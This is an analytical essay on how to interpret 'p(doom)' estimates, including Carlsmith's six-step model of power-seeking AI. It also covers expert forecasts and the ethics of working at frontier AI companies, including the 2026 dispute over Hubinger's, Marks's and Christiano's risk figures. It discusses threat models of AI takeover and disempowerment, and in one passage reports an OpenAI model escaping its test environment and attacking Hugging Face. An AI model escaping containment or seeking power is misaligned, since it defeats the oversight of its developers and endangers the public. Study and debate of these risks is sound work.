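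Achiam's other posts suggest that he had several reasons. In November 2022 he called worried people's timelines and probabilities "way, way out of connection to reality", which fits the first row. In 2023 he called a sudden leap in AI's abilities "extremely unlikely", on physical grounds. He also expected people and AI to collaborate instead of competing for resources, and thought that AI "won't have to take what it is given freely", since businesses were eager to hand over decisions. An AI system that gains power this way might end human control without violence, and his one-in-a-million estimate wouldn't include that outcome.

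Like Fouchier, Achiam can't have been reckless about a risk he sincerely thought negligible. But his one in a million is much harder to defend than Amodei's 25 percent, because it leaves almost no room for being wrong. A critic who went by the numbers alone would still conclude that Achiam was the more responsible person to have at an AI company.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is an example of how to publish an estimate that readers can examine step by step. It divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, wrote it while at the foundation Open Philanthropy and made a first version public in April 2021.

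| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible to build AI that plans, understands the world and beats the best humans at advanced tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than ones that only seem aligned | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
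| The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In full, the calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

The estimated risk rises as earlier steps are assumed to have happened. It is 8 percent if it becomes possible to build such systems, and 10 percent if people also have strong incentives to do so. If alignment then proves much harder to achieve than the appearance of alignment, the estimate is 25 percent, coincidentally the same as Amodei's. It reaches 38 percent once misaligned systems have also done a trillion dollars of damage.

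Carlsmith's 5 percent covers only AI systems that seek power against human wishes, so even that figure isn't a complete p(doom). He noted that there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI". Amodei's range includes deliberate misuse, for example, but Carlsmith's calculation does not. Carlsmith also didn't try to work out which measures would reduce the risk.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. Many combinations of changes could produce that increase. Raising the first step from 65 to 85 percent and the third from 40 to 60 gives 10.1 percent, as does a much smaller increase in each of the first five steps. *AI Probability Trees*, a plain-language summary, calls the breakdown helpful but notes that Carlsmith no longer fully endorses the original percentages. They are now mainly of historical interest, as a record of his reasoning in 2021.

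Splitting a claim into steps can also distort the estimate. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complained that Carlsmith might push estimates down by asking what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what has to go right for humanity to become safe. Suppose someone answers 80 percent at every step. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, its probability is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. If safety requires six things to go right, the probability of safety is 26 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 74 percent.

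Adding steps makes this worse, since twelve steps at 80 percent each multiply to only 7 percent. Carlsmith accepted that this was a fair worry, but answered in a discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that refusing to split a claim is also risky, because people may overlook how many separate things have to be true. Trying both framings is probably the best check. A forecaster who gets 26 percent one way and 74 percent the other doesn't yet have a stable opinion.

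### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table gives their median probabilities of an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, both if progress is slow (AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030) and if it is rapid.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
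| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert thus sees about five times as much risk under rapid progress as under slow progress by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as much by 2030. An unconditional estimate also requires the probability of rapid progress. Someone who shared the median opinions and gave rapid progress a one in four chance would get 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 percent by 2100. At even odds, the result would be 6 percent. Both calculations ignore speeds between slow and rapid.

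Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. If they are right, a company can add to the risk by speeding up the whole field, even if its own systems never hurt anyone.

Achiam's estimate also looks low next to the panel's answers. Even assuming slow progress, the panel's estimate of 0.08 percent by 2030 is 800 times one in a million. The panel was considering a less extreme event, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, so the two estimates could be consistent, but only if such a disaster very seldom goes on to kill everyone.

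One of the panel's forecasts is unconditional and much higher. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the general public 35 percent. A headline could truthfully cite the 62 percent as the chance experts give of an AI disaster, but many readers would mistake it for a p(doom), even though a single plane crash can kill more than 50 people.

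### The case against a single number

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to giving a single p(doom). They call the practice "defeatist" because it hides the difference between people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe and people who think it can but won't.

Suppose two researchers both put the risk of catastrophe at 60 percent. The first thinks the risk would be the same whatever governments did. The second thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a treaty that stops the development of superintelligence, and puts the risk at 6 percent with the treaty and 66 percent without it. Her total is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 66 = 60 percent, so she thinks securing the treaty would remove nine tenths of the danger. If listeners assume that everyone with a high number agrees with the first researcher, they may give up on a treaty, which could help make the prediction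 come true.

Yudkowsky has suggested asking people instead for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. That question directs attention to what can be done, but other writers on AI safety have pointed out that it doesn't specify who would adopt the policy, or how small the remaining risk must be before extinction counts as prevented.

Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, identified a related difficulty. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid heading for the earth and were certain that engineers would deflect it. The probability of extinction would be about zero, but the engineers would still need to deflect the asteroid. For asteroids, we can solve this by estimating the risk if people do nothing. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that customers want. A p(doom) therefore depends on some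 unstated amount of safety work, and a low one may hold only if that work continues.

Another objection is that these probabilities have no agreed basis. Astronomers who start with different guesses about an asteroid soon converge, because they share a theory of orbits and every observation counts for or against a collision. Two people who disagree about AI may have no theory in common. One might expect advanced systems to deceive their makers, while the other expects institutions to keep such systems in check. Both expected AI to improve in 2025 without killing everyone, so neither has a reason to change their estimate now that it has. Some evidence may even widen their disagreement, as when a new model discovers hundreds of security flaws and one of them sees a weapon while the other sees a way to repair software.

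This objection is right about uneventful years but goes too far if it implies that evidence can never help. People who argue about AI also argue about algorithms, economics and politics, and they can test some of those claims. Suppose an experiment produces a result that is twice as likely if the pessimist's theory is true as if it is false. A person who began at 50 percent should move to 67, and one who began at 1 percent should move to 2. After seven independent results of this kind, they would be at 99 and 56 percent, so they would still disagree but both would be alarmed. This works only if the two agree in advance on which results would count as evidence, and they would probably learn more from trying to agree on that than from exchanging percentages.

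### The case for giving numbers anyway

The usual alternative to a numerical estimate is a verbal one, which is worse. When Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's report to reviewers, it asked them for rough probabilities, and its *Alignment report reviewer questions* explained that even these were preferable to words like "plausible", "unlikely" and "significant risk". Two reviewers who both wrote "significant risk" might not discover that their estimates differed by a factor of 50.

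In 2023, Paul Christiano gave a 20 percent probability that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprints both figures, each with an outcome, a period and a condition. Those few extra words let readers see which figure refers to deaths, and let anyone who doubts that such AI is coming discount the numbers accordingly.

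The objections to p(doom) are mostly objections to giving one number without this information. Asking a few questions can recover much of it.

| Question | Amodei, 2025 | Achiam, about 2022 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens? | Things go "really, really badly" | Everyone is dead | Humanity permanently loses power | Over 10% of people die within five years |
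| By when? | Not stated | Within ten years | 2070 | 2100 |
| From what cause? | Not stated; misuse included in 2023 | AGI, from the context | AI that seeks power | AI directly |
| Assuming what? | Not stated | Nothing stated | Nothing | Rapid progress by 2030 |
| Whose work? | Everyone's | Everyone's | Everyone's | Everyone's |
| Probability | 25% | 0.0001% | 5% | 10% |

None of the four figures gives anyone's own-work risk or marginal effect, so a reader who suspects recklessness has to ask about those separately.

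Another useful question is what the speaker would do differently if the number were twice as high, since someone who would carry on regardless isn't using the estimate to decide anything. Elon Musk, who has put his own p(doom) as high as 20 percent, came close to answering it in July 2025, just after the release of his company's Grok-4 model. Axios reports that he thought AI would most likely turn out well but had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". That remark is more useful than the 20 percent figure for proving conscious disregard of a risk.

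## Joe Carlsmith's decision to join a company he thinks could cause extinction

At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. His six-step estimate of the risk of catastrophe had risen above 10 percent by 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives his reasons for the move and many of the reasons against it, and discusses the danger that might come through Anthropic and the difference his own work there might make.

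### Five separate judgments

Carlsmith thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. This is an estimate of field risk, and readers can't infer anything about Anthropic from it alone.

Carlsmith also writes that Anthropic itself has "a serious chance" of bringing about humanity's extinction or disempowerment, or of "playing an important role" in it, and that everyone who decides to work there should "face this fact directly". He gives no number for this chance. He thinks competition pushes Anthropic towards dangerous choices, just as it pushes other companies.

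Even so, he believes Anthropic does more good than harm on average across the ways things might turn out. A leading AI company can study the most capable models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and support regulation with unusual credibility. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do these things, and that the value of doing so outweighs what it adds to the race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be.

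Carlsmith would consider working at a company that did more harm than good, provided that his own work there was beneficial overall. He thinks his background suits him to writing about Claude's character, but he takes seriously the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey written instructions about their character. If so, improving those instructions would do little to reduce the danger, and his job would be much less useful.

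Finally, he objects to any private company having the power to expose everyone alive to such a danger. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic or any other company to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

All five claims can be true together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that every catastrophe has a single source.

| Situation | Risk through Anthropic | Risk through everyone else | Total |
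|---|---|---|---|
| The race continues as it is | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Anthropic closes and the others continue | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| Governments stop everyone until the work is safe | 0% | 3% | 3% |

The field risk is 20 percent. Anthropic's own 6 percent is serious, but the total would be 1 percentage point higher without the company. If Carlsmith's work lowers the total by a further thousandth of a point, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is 80,000 lives saved in expectation. The last row, a general halt, is so much better than the others that he can support it without thinking that Anthropic should close alone.

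The table also shows how much the third judgment requires. Anthropic's departure would raise the total risk only if the risk from everyone else rose by more than the 6 points that the departure removes, which here means growing by almost half. The more danger Carlsmith concedes that his employer poses, the more good he has to believe it does elsewhere. The requirement is looser if "playing an important role" includes disasters that would have happened without Anthropic. His judgment also covers benefits other than a lower risk of extinction. Still, a reader who accepts the second judgment has good reason to doubt the third.

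Carlsmith therefore never uses the distinction between the field's risk and Anthropic's own to excuse the company. In the Model Penal Code's terms, he grants that he is aware of the risk and that it is substantial, so any defence of Anthropic's work has to show that the risk is justified.

### Whether someone else would build it anyway

Carlsmith doesn't think curing diseases and making people rich, the most popular justification for building superintelligence, is currently worth the danger. In a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he adds that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years for safer methods. He thinks the only viable justification left is that someone else will build it otherwise.

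This replacement argument compares two probabilities. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if a careful company builds superintelligence, s the chance if a less careful rival does, and q the chance that such a rival succeeds if the careful company abstains. If there is no danger when nobody builds it, then building is the safer choice only when

r < q × s

Suppose the careful company believes that r is 15 percent, s is 20 percent and q is 90 percent. Abstaining would then leave a risk of 0.9 × 20 = 18 percent, so building seems to reduce the risk by 3 percentage points. Small changes to these assumptions can reverse this result.

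| Assumption | Risk if the company builds | Risk if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own estimates are right | 15% | 18% |
| A rival would succeed only 70% of the time | 15% | 14% |
| The company's presence makes everyone hurry, adding 4 points | 19% | 18% |
| The company is no more careful than its rivals | 20% | 18% |

Real replacement is easier to assume than to show. Carlsmith tests it by imagining the AI industry without Anthropic, which he thinks would be worse than the industry with it. He warns in his footnotes that this exercise should also include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If several hundred people who care about safety were working for governments, universities and other companies, the world without Anthropic might look considerably better than if those people were simply left out.

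People may also be tempted to apply the argument selectively. Carlsmith thinks he is "especially well-positioned" to do his new job, which implies that Anthropic could not easily replace him. His defence of building superintelligence, however, depends on other companies being ready to take Anthropic's place. Both can be true, because writing about an AI system's character is rarer work than training a large model. But people generally have an interest in believing that others would do the same harm in their place, even when they think their good work depends on them.

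Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, told an audience of language model researchers in October 2025 that people aren't interchangeable. He was explaining why someone who studies present harms can't simply switch to studying future ones (Carlini 2025, *Are large language models worth it?*, the written version of the talk). If he is right, a company that loses an exceptional engineer doesn't get the same work from the next applicant, and her departure slows it down more than "they would just hire someone else" implies.

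Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers have helped speed up AI, citing Dario Amodei's work on early GPT models. He also mentions evidence that some early investors got the impression that Anthropic, which now pushes the frontier, had committed not to. He credits the company for holding back in the past, somewhat to its own disadvantage. Still, Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race weakens any appeal to the race as an excuse, by analogy with the Code's rule on self-made emergencies.

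### Judging the question with money at stake

Everyone who weighs these probabilities inside Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares in the company. He might one day conclude that further training was unsafe, and saying so could cost him a lot of money.

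Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and would be greatest for a decision such as dropping out of the race. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. He said openly that he was giving weight both to being able to give some of the money away and to wanting security, freedom and help for his family. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion reported hardly ever thinking about the share price when arguing internally for commercially costly measures. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions.

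The employee had a better point about where bias comes from, and named friends, status and the pleasure of being an insider as stronger pressures than money. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes a similar bias in his own past, which refusing shares wouldn't have removed. In Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he recalls playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He writes that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

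### Harms that people do together

Philosophers distrusted the argument that "someone else would do it" long before AI companies existed. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the next, each bandit takes one bean from every villager. The villagers go just as hungry, but no single bandit has made a difference that any of them could notice.

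Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count. By that reasoning, an engineer who adds a ten-thousandth of a point to the risk of extinction can't treat that addition as zero. But if one of Glover's bandits stays at home, his hundred beans stay in the bowls, whereas the replacement argument about AI companies assumes that another bandit will take them.

Derek Parfit discussed a closer case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. On his account, the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented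 the harm if they had all acted differently.

If it would take all the leading AI companies to stop a catastrophe, each of them belongs to the group that could together prevent it, even if its departure alone would change nothing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can excuse itself by pointing to the other. A person whose work only makes AI safer may fall outside the group, because the others could have prevented the disaster without her doing anything differently. Carlsmith's position is less clear, because instructions that make Claude trustworthy probably reduce some risks but also make it easier to sell.

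Parfit's chapter also helps Carlsmith because one of the five mistakes it describes is dividing a group's total effect by the number of members and treating the result as what each person did. On this view, an equal share of Anthropic's risk would be a poor measure of any employee's responsibility, and Carlsmith is right to ask what his own work would change. He would be wrong only if he asked nothing else. The charge of recklessness is therefore much stronger against the company than against him.

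A defender of Anthropic can answer that a duty to act as a group depends on a group being willing to act. Carlsmith considers the idea that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains by racing but all would be better off if nobody did. Some decision theories tell a participant to follow the policy she would want everyone who reasons like her to follow. Carlsmith replies that some companies seem ready to race whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would have no bearing on what they do.

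That is a reply to people who want Anthropic to stop alone, but not to people who want it to seek an agreement with its rivals. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should be ready to support efforts to hold everyone back. He finds it plausible that he would push harder for AI regulation than the company does, though he doesn't know the details of its policy work.

### Imposing a risk without consent

Someone can accept every number in the replacement argument and still think Anthropic's work is wrong because the people it might kill haven't agreed to the risk. This objection would apply even if a company lowered the world's risk from 21 to 20 percent by running a 6 percent risk of its own.

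AI companies chose to impose a far greater risk on strangers than drivers do, and they did so before any rules comparable to traffic laws existed. One reply is that we all impose risks on strangers without their consent, as drivers do on pedestrians. But the risk from one journey is tiny, pedestrians usually benefit from roads too, and voters can change the traffic laws.

A better reply is that abstaining doesn't obtain anyone's consent either. If rivals continue, the same people face a danger they never accepted, and it may be larger. A passenger who grabs the wheel when a bus driver faints is excused for not asking the other passengers first, but only because she had no time to ask and didn't cause the emergency. AI companies have had years to ask. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey would refuse to accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for large benefits, so the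 answer might well be no.

Carlsmith concedes most of this objection in his fifth judgment. He extends that judgment to governments, which he thinks should ideally not be in this position either, though he is less sure the world can avoid it. When a commenter asked why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", he said he had hesitated over the second condition. He wanted to work out what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions, and said he might still sign.

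Getting consent is difficult because eight billion people will never agree unanimously, and a majority may not be entitled to gamble with everyone else's lives. But this difficulty arises only for AI that is otherwise safe. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, so for now the lack of both consent and a plan counts against building it.

### Bengio's call to leave

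Bengio published his essay on October 8, 2026, and addressed it to researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work. He writes that he isn't judging people who stay, and grants that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

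He also rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, along with each American company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He writes that none of these companies is ready to build AI safely. Carlsmith agrees, so this point can't settle their disagreement. If a dangerously unprepared company stops building AI, the work may be left to others who are even less prepared.

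Bengio's argument is stronger when he describes another place to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. A researcher who removes a thousandth of a point of risk at Anthropic but could remove two thousandths at LawZero should move, even though she is doing good in her present job. Carlsmith names this kind of opportunity cost as a major source of his uncertainty, but chose not to explain his thinking about it. Bengio has an interest in making this argument, since he is recruiting.

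Bengio also writes, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Many people would accept this as a standard for how the world should build AI, but it doesn't help an employee decide whether to stay or leave, because some risk remains either way.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes how the choice looks to former colleagues who want to do right. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, another employee who had resigned, on the "resignation" of those who stay, keep their heads down and try to make their own part safe. Benton thought he could do more by helping outsiders see what happens inside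 the companies, because he doubts that politicians will restrain a danger they can't see.

Some of those who stayed had already asked for help in slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It cites the "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Someone who sincerely believed the replacement argument would ask for this, but signing requires little of an employee, and the statement doesn't commit anyone to using the tools for a slowdown that it requests.

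Three weeks after Bengio's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander defended staying. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), he opposes the view that the only ethical course is to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", whatever happens to the race afterwards. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can pause together just before superintelligence and use the time their lead gives them to make it safe. They would also need good safety researchers, or that time would be wasted.

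Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people who help to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He thinks resigning while sounding the alarm clearly works. The effect may depend on how many people resign. One researcher's exit leaves a single vacancy, but if a whole safety team left on the same day, the company would struggle to replace them and governments would probably notice. The company's systems might also become more dangerous, as Alexander fears.

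The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Alexander's fallback amounts to the same thing as crude calls to win the race, which hold that AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should go faster. Every competitor can say this. If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong, so a company that believes this about itself should lower its confidence before estimating r. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that he had always put agreements first and accepts that the safer companies might fail to reach one.

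A company could also test the replacement argument instead of assuming it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its work on more capable AI, move those staff to safety research and products, and resume if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. If rivals carried on, the company would have lost some of its lead but gained evidence about q. Irving admits that this evidence would be ambiguous and that companies aren't used to acting on such evidence.

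Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Readers asked him under what conditions Anthropic should drop out, and one quoted Holden Karnofsky, who was also at Anthropic, on a similar question. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade anyone else, which he called an inherently difficult political judgment.

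A condition like that makes it easy for someone with a stake in the work to continue. Carlini, who says he doesn't know whether large language models are worth their risks, recommends writing down "if-then statements" to decide in advance how to respond if a danger appears. He believes he would quit if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits, but warns readers that he profits from the technology's success. Carlsmith's essay includes one such statement about himself, that he will have a strong reason to leave if the job keeps him from writing publicly as he wants to, but none about when Anthropic should stop.

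## The September 2026 dispute over Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in posts on X. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives".

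Coxon saw a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. He thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such technology.

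Coxon also claimed that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied within a day that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to find one.

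Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low" and was "worried" that AI might soon improve itself until it threatened humanity's existence. Several early reports left out these remarks, which appear in a BBC News story that Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted.

### What each of Hubinger's statements measures

| Hubinger's statement | What it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade | Field risk, with no condition stated | How much of the risk comes through Anthropic |
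| The risk from existing models is "low" | Field risk from today's systems only | How soon that will change |
| AI that improves itself might threaten humanity | The route he expects a catastrophe to take | How likely that route is |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Anthropic's own work | How dangerous it would be to go ahead without one |
| Anthropic is "trying its best" | Anthropic's effort | Whether its best is good enough |

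Only the top two rows concern the size of a risk, and neither is about Anthropic in particular. The remark about the missing plan is about Anthropic, and it is more damaging to the company than the percentage. The table includes no estimate of marginal effect, so Hubinger didn't say whether the world would be safer if Anthropic, or his own team, didn't exist.

The risk can be low now and high over ten years if nearly all the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. In that case, the risk if someone builds those systems must be higher than the published figure. Suppose Hubinger thinks there is an even chance of superintelligence within the decade, and that AI could not kill everyone without it. His "more than 10 percent" would then mean more than 20 percent if superintelligence arrives, and that figure matters more for a company trying to build it.

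Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here," and the rest of his sentence supports Coxon's claim about beliefs. He probably didn't mean to endorse Coxon's charge that neither company is acting responsibly, because he also said that Anthropic is trying its best. Coxon's deadline was "the end of the decade," or about 2030, while Hubinger's was "the next decade," which runs to 2036. This difference may explain why Shendruk attached the earlier date to Hubinger's figure.

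### Marks's thread and the July letter

Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, posted a longer explanation and said he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe "their technology" could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. "Their technology" is closer to an admission about the developers' own work than Hubinger's "AI", although Marks gave no number and named no company in that sentence.

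Marks gave two reasons why developers continue. One is the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first, which is the replacement argument that Carlsmith examined. The other is "commercial incentives", which a defender of the companies would rather not concede. Under the Model Penal Code a risk has to be justifiable, and wanting to make money is a poor justification for endangering everyone alive.

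Marks also described developers' plan for aligning AI, "insofar as there is a plan". He said they have methods that can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but none that can reliably align them. They hope to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment research to align its successor better than people can align current systems. Marks ended by saying he works on safety because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction. This is the only claim in either man's posts about the difference his own work makes.

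Both Marks and the journalists covering him pointed to the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It came out on July 28 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the total later passed 1,300. An OpenAI model had recently escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and even Joshua Achiam, who had once put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at one in a million.

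Achiam's signature is less surprising than it looks, because the letter contains no probability. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* praises the letter's wording for letting people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Signers also didn't have to agree that anyone should slow down yet. It would therefore be wrong to cite the letter as evidence that 1,300 people believe the risk is 10 percent.

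Most employees didn't sign either. By the evening of July 28, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces. The shares are approximate because the count took employee numbers from LinkedIn. People who didn't sign may not have seen the letter in time.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter too mild. In his summary, some experts put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others put it at more than 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, "it'd be closed immediately". The comparison is fair to the field as a whole, but no authority can halt AI development with one order, as a town can close a bridge. The signers were asking for help to create the means to do so.

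### Paul Christiano's changing conditions

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He warned that humans would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it "without more robust alignment". But *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives unconditional figures in a footnote, putting the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He said they were meant to convey roughly how big he thought the problem was.

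In November he gave more numbers, first when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and a week later on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

| Occasion in 2026 | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| September statement | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| Hinton Lectures | AI takeover | Not stated | Everyone builds AI as fast and as easily as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
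| Hinton Lectures | People are dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of misaligned AI | One year | None | "maybe 20 percent" |
| Podcast | AI takeover | One year | None | About 10% |
| Podcast | AI takeover | One year | Developers race without precautions | "significantly more than" 10% |

Christiano's unconditional estimate of the risk of AI takeover within one year rose from 4 to about 10 percent in two months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that many mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems were among his reasons for the change. The 20 percent figure doesn't conflict with the 10 percent figure, because it also includes people whose lives are disrupted by what Christiano called "collateral damage".

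*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by suggesting that a coin toss might be the best odds we get of avoiding a takeover. This is backwards, because the coin toss was Christiano's estimate for the most careless way of developing AI. His overall estimates of the risk were much lower.

On the podcast Christiano also gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year unless the industry slows down. He allowed for a slowdown in his 10 percent figure but not in the one third. If a slowdown would make superintelligence less likely, its overall probability is below one third. Dividing the 10 percent by that probability gives a risk from superintelligence above 30 percent, assuming that no lesser system could take over.

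### Boeing's head of safety

Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

This is a better comparison than the airplane in the New York Times essay. It places the danger in the next generation of aircraft, which matches Hubinger's low estimate for existing models. The speaker has a comparable job, and the remark about not knowing how to make the aircraft safe is close to what Hubinger wrote about Anthropic's lack of a plan. Only the percentage is misleading, because readers will assume it refers to Boeing's aircraft. A closer match would be a safety chief who said there was a one in ten chance that some manufacturer's next aircraft, whether Boeing's or a competitor's, would kill everyone on earth.

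If a safety chief said that, the public would be right to demand that regulators ground the whole industry's new designs. They would also want to know why Boeing was still building its own. But few people would be angry at the safety chief, who had told them something they badly needed to know.

Newport went much further than Axios. He read the posts as an admission that Anthropic was building a weapon of mass destruction, and wrote that its employees had declared they "have no interest in stopping". Hubinger and Marks said neither. A weapon is made to do harm, and an accidental catastrophe isn't evidence of that purpose. Marks had written that many employees "desperately want to slow down", and linked to the letter he had signed.

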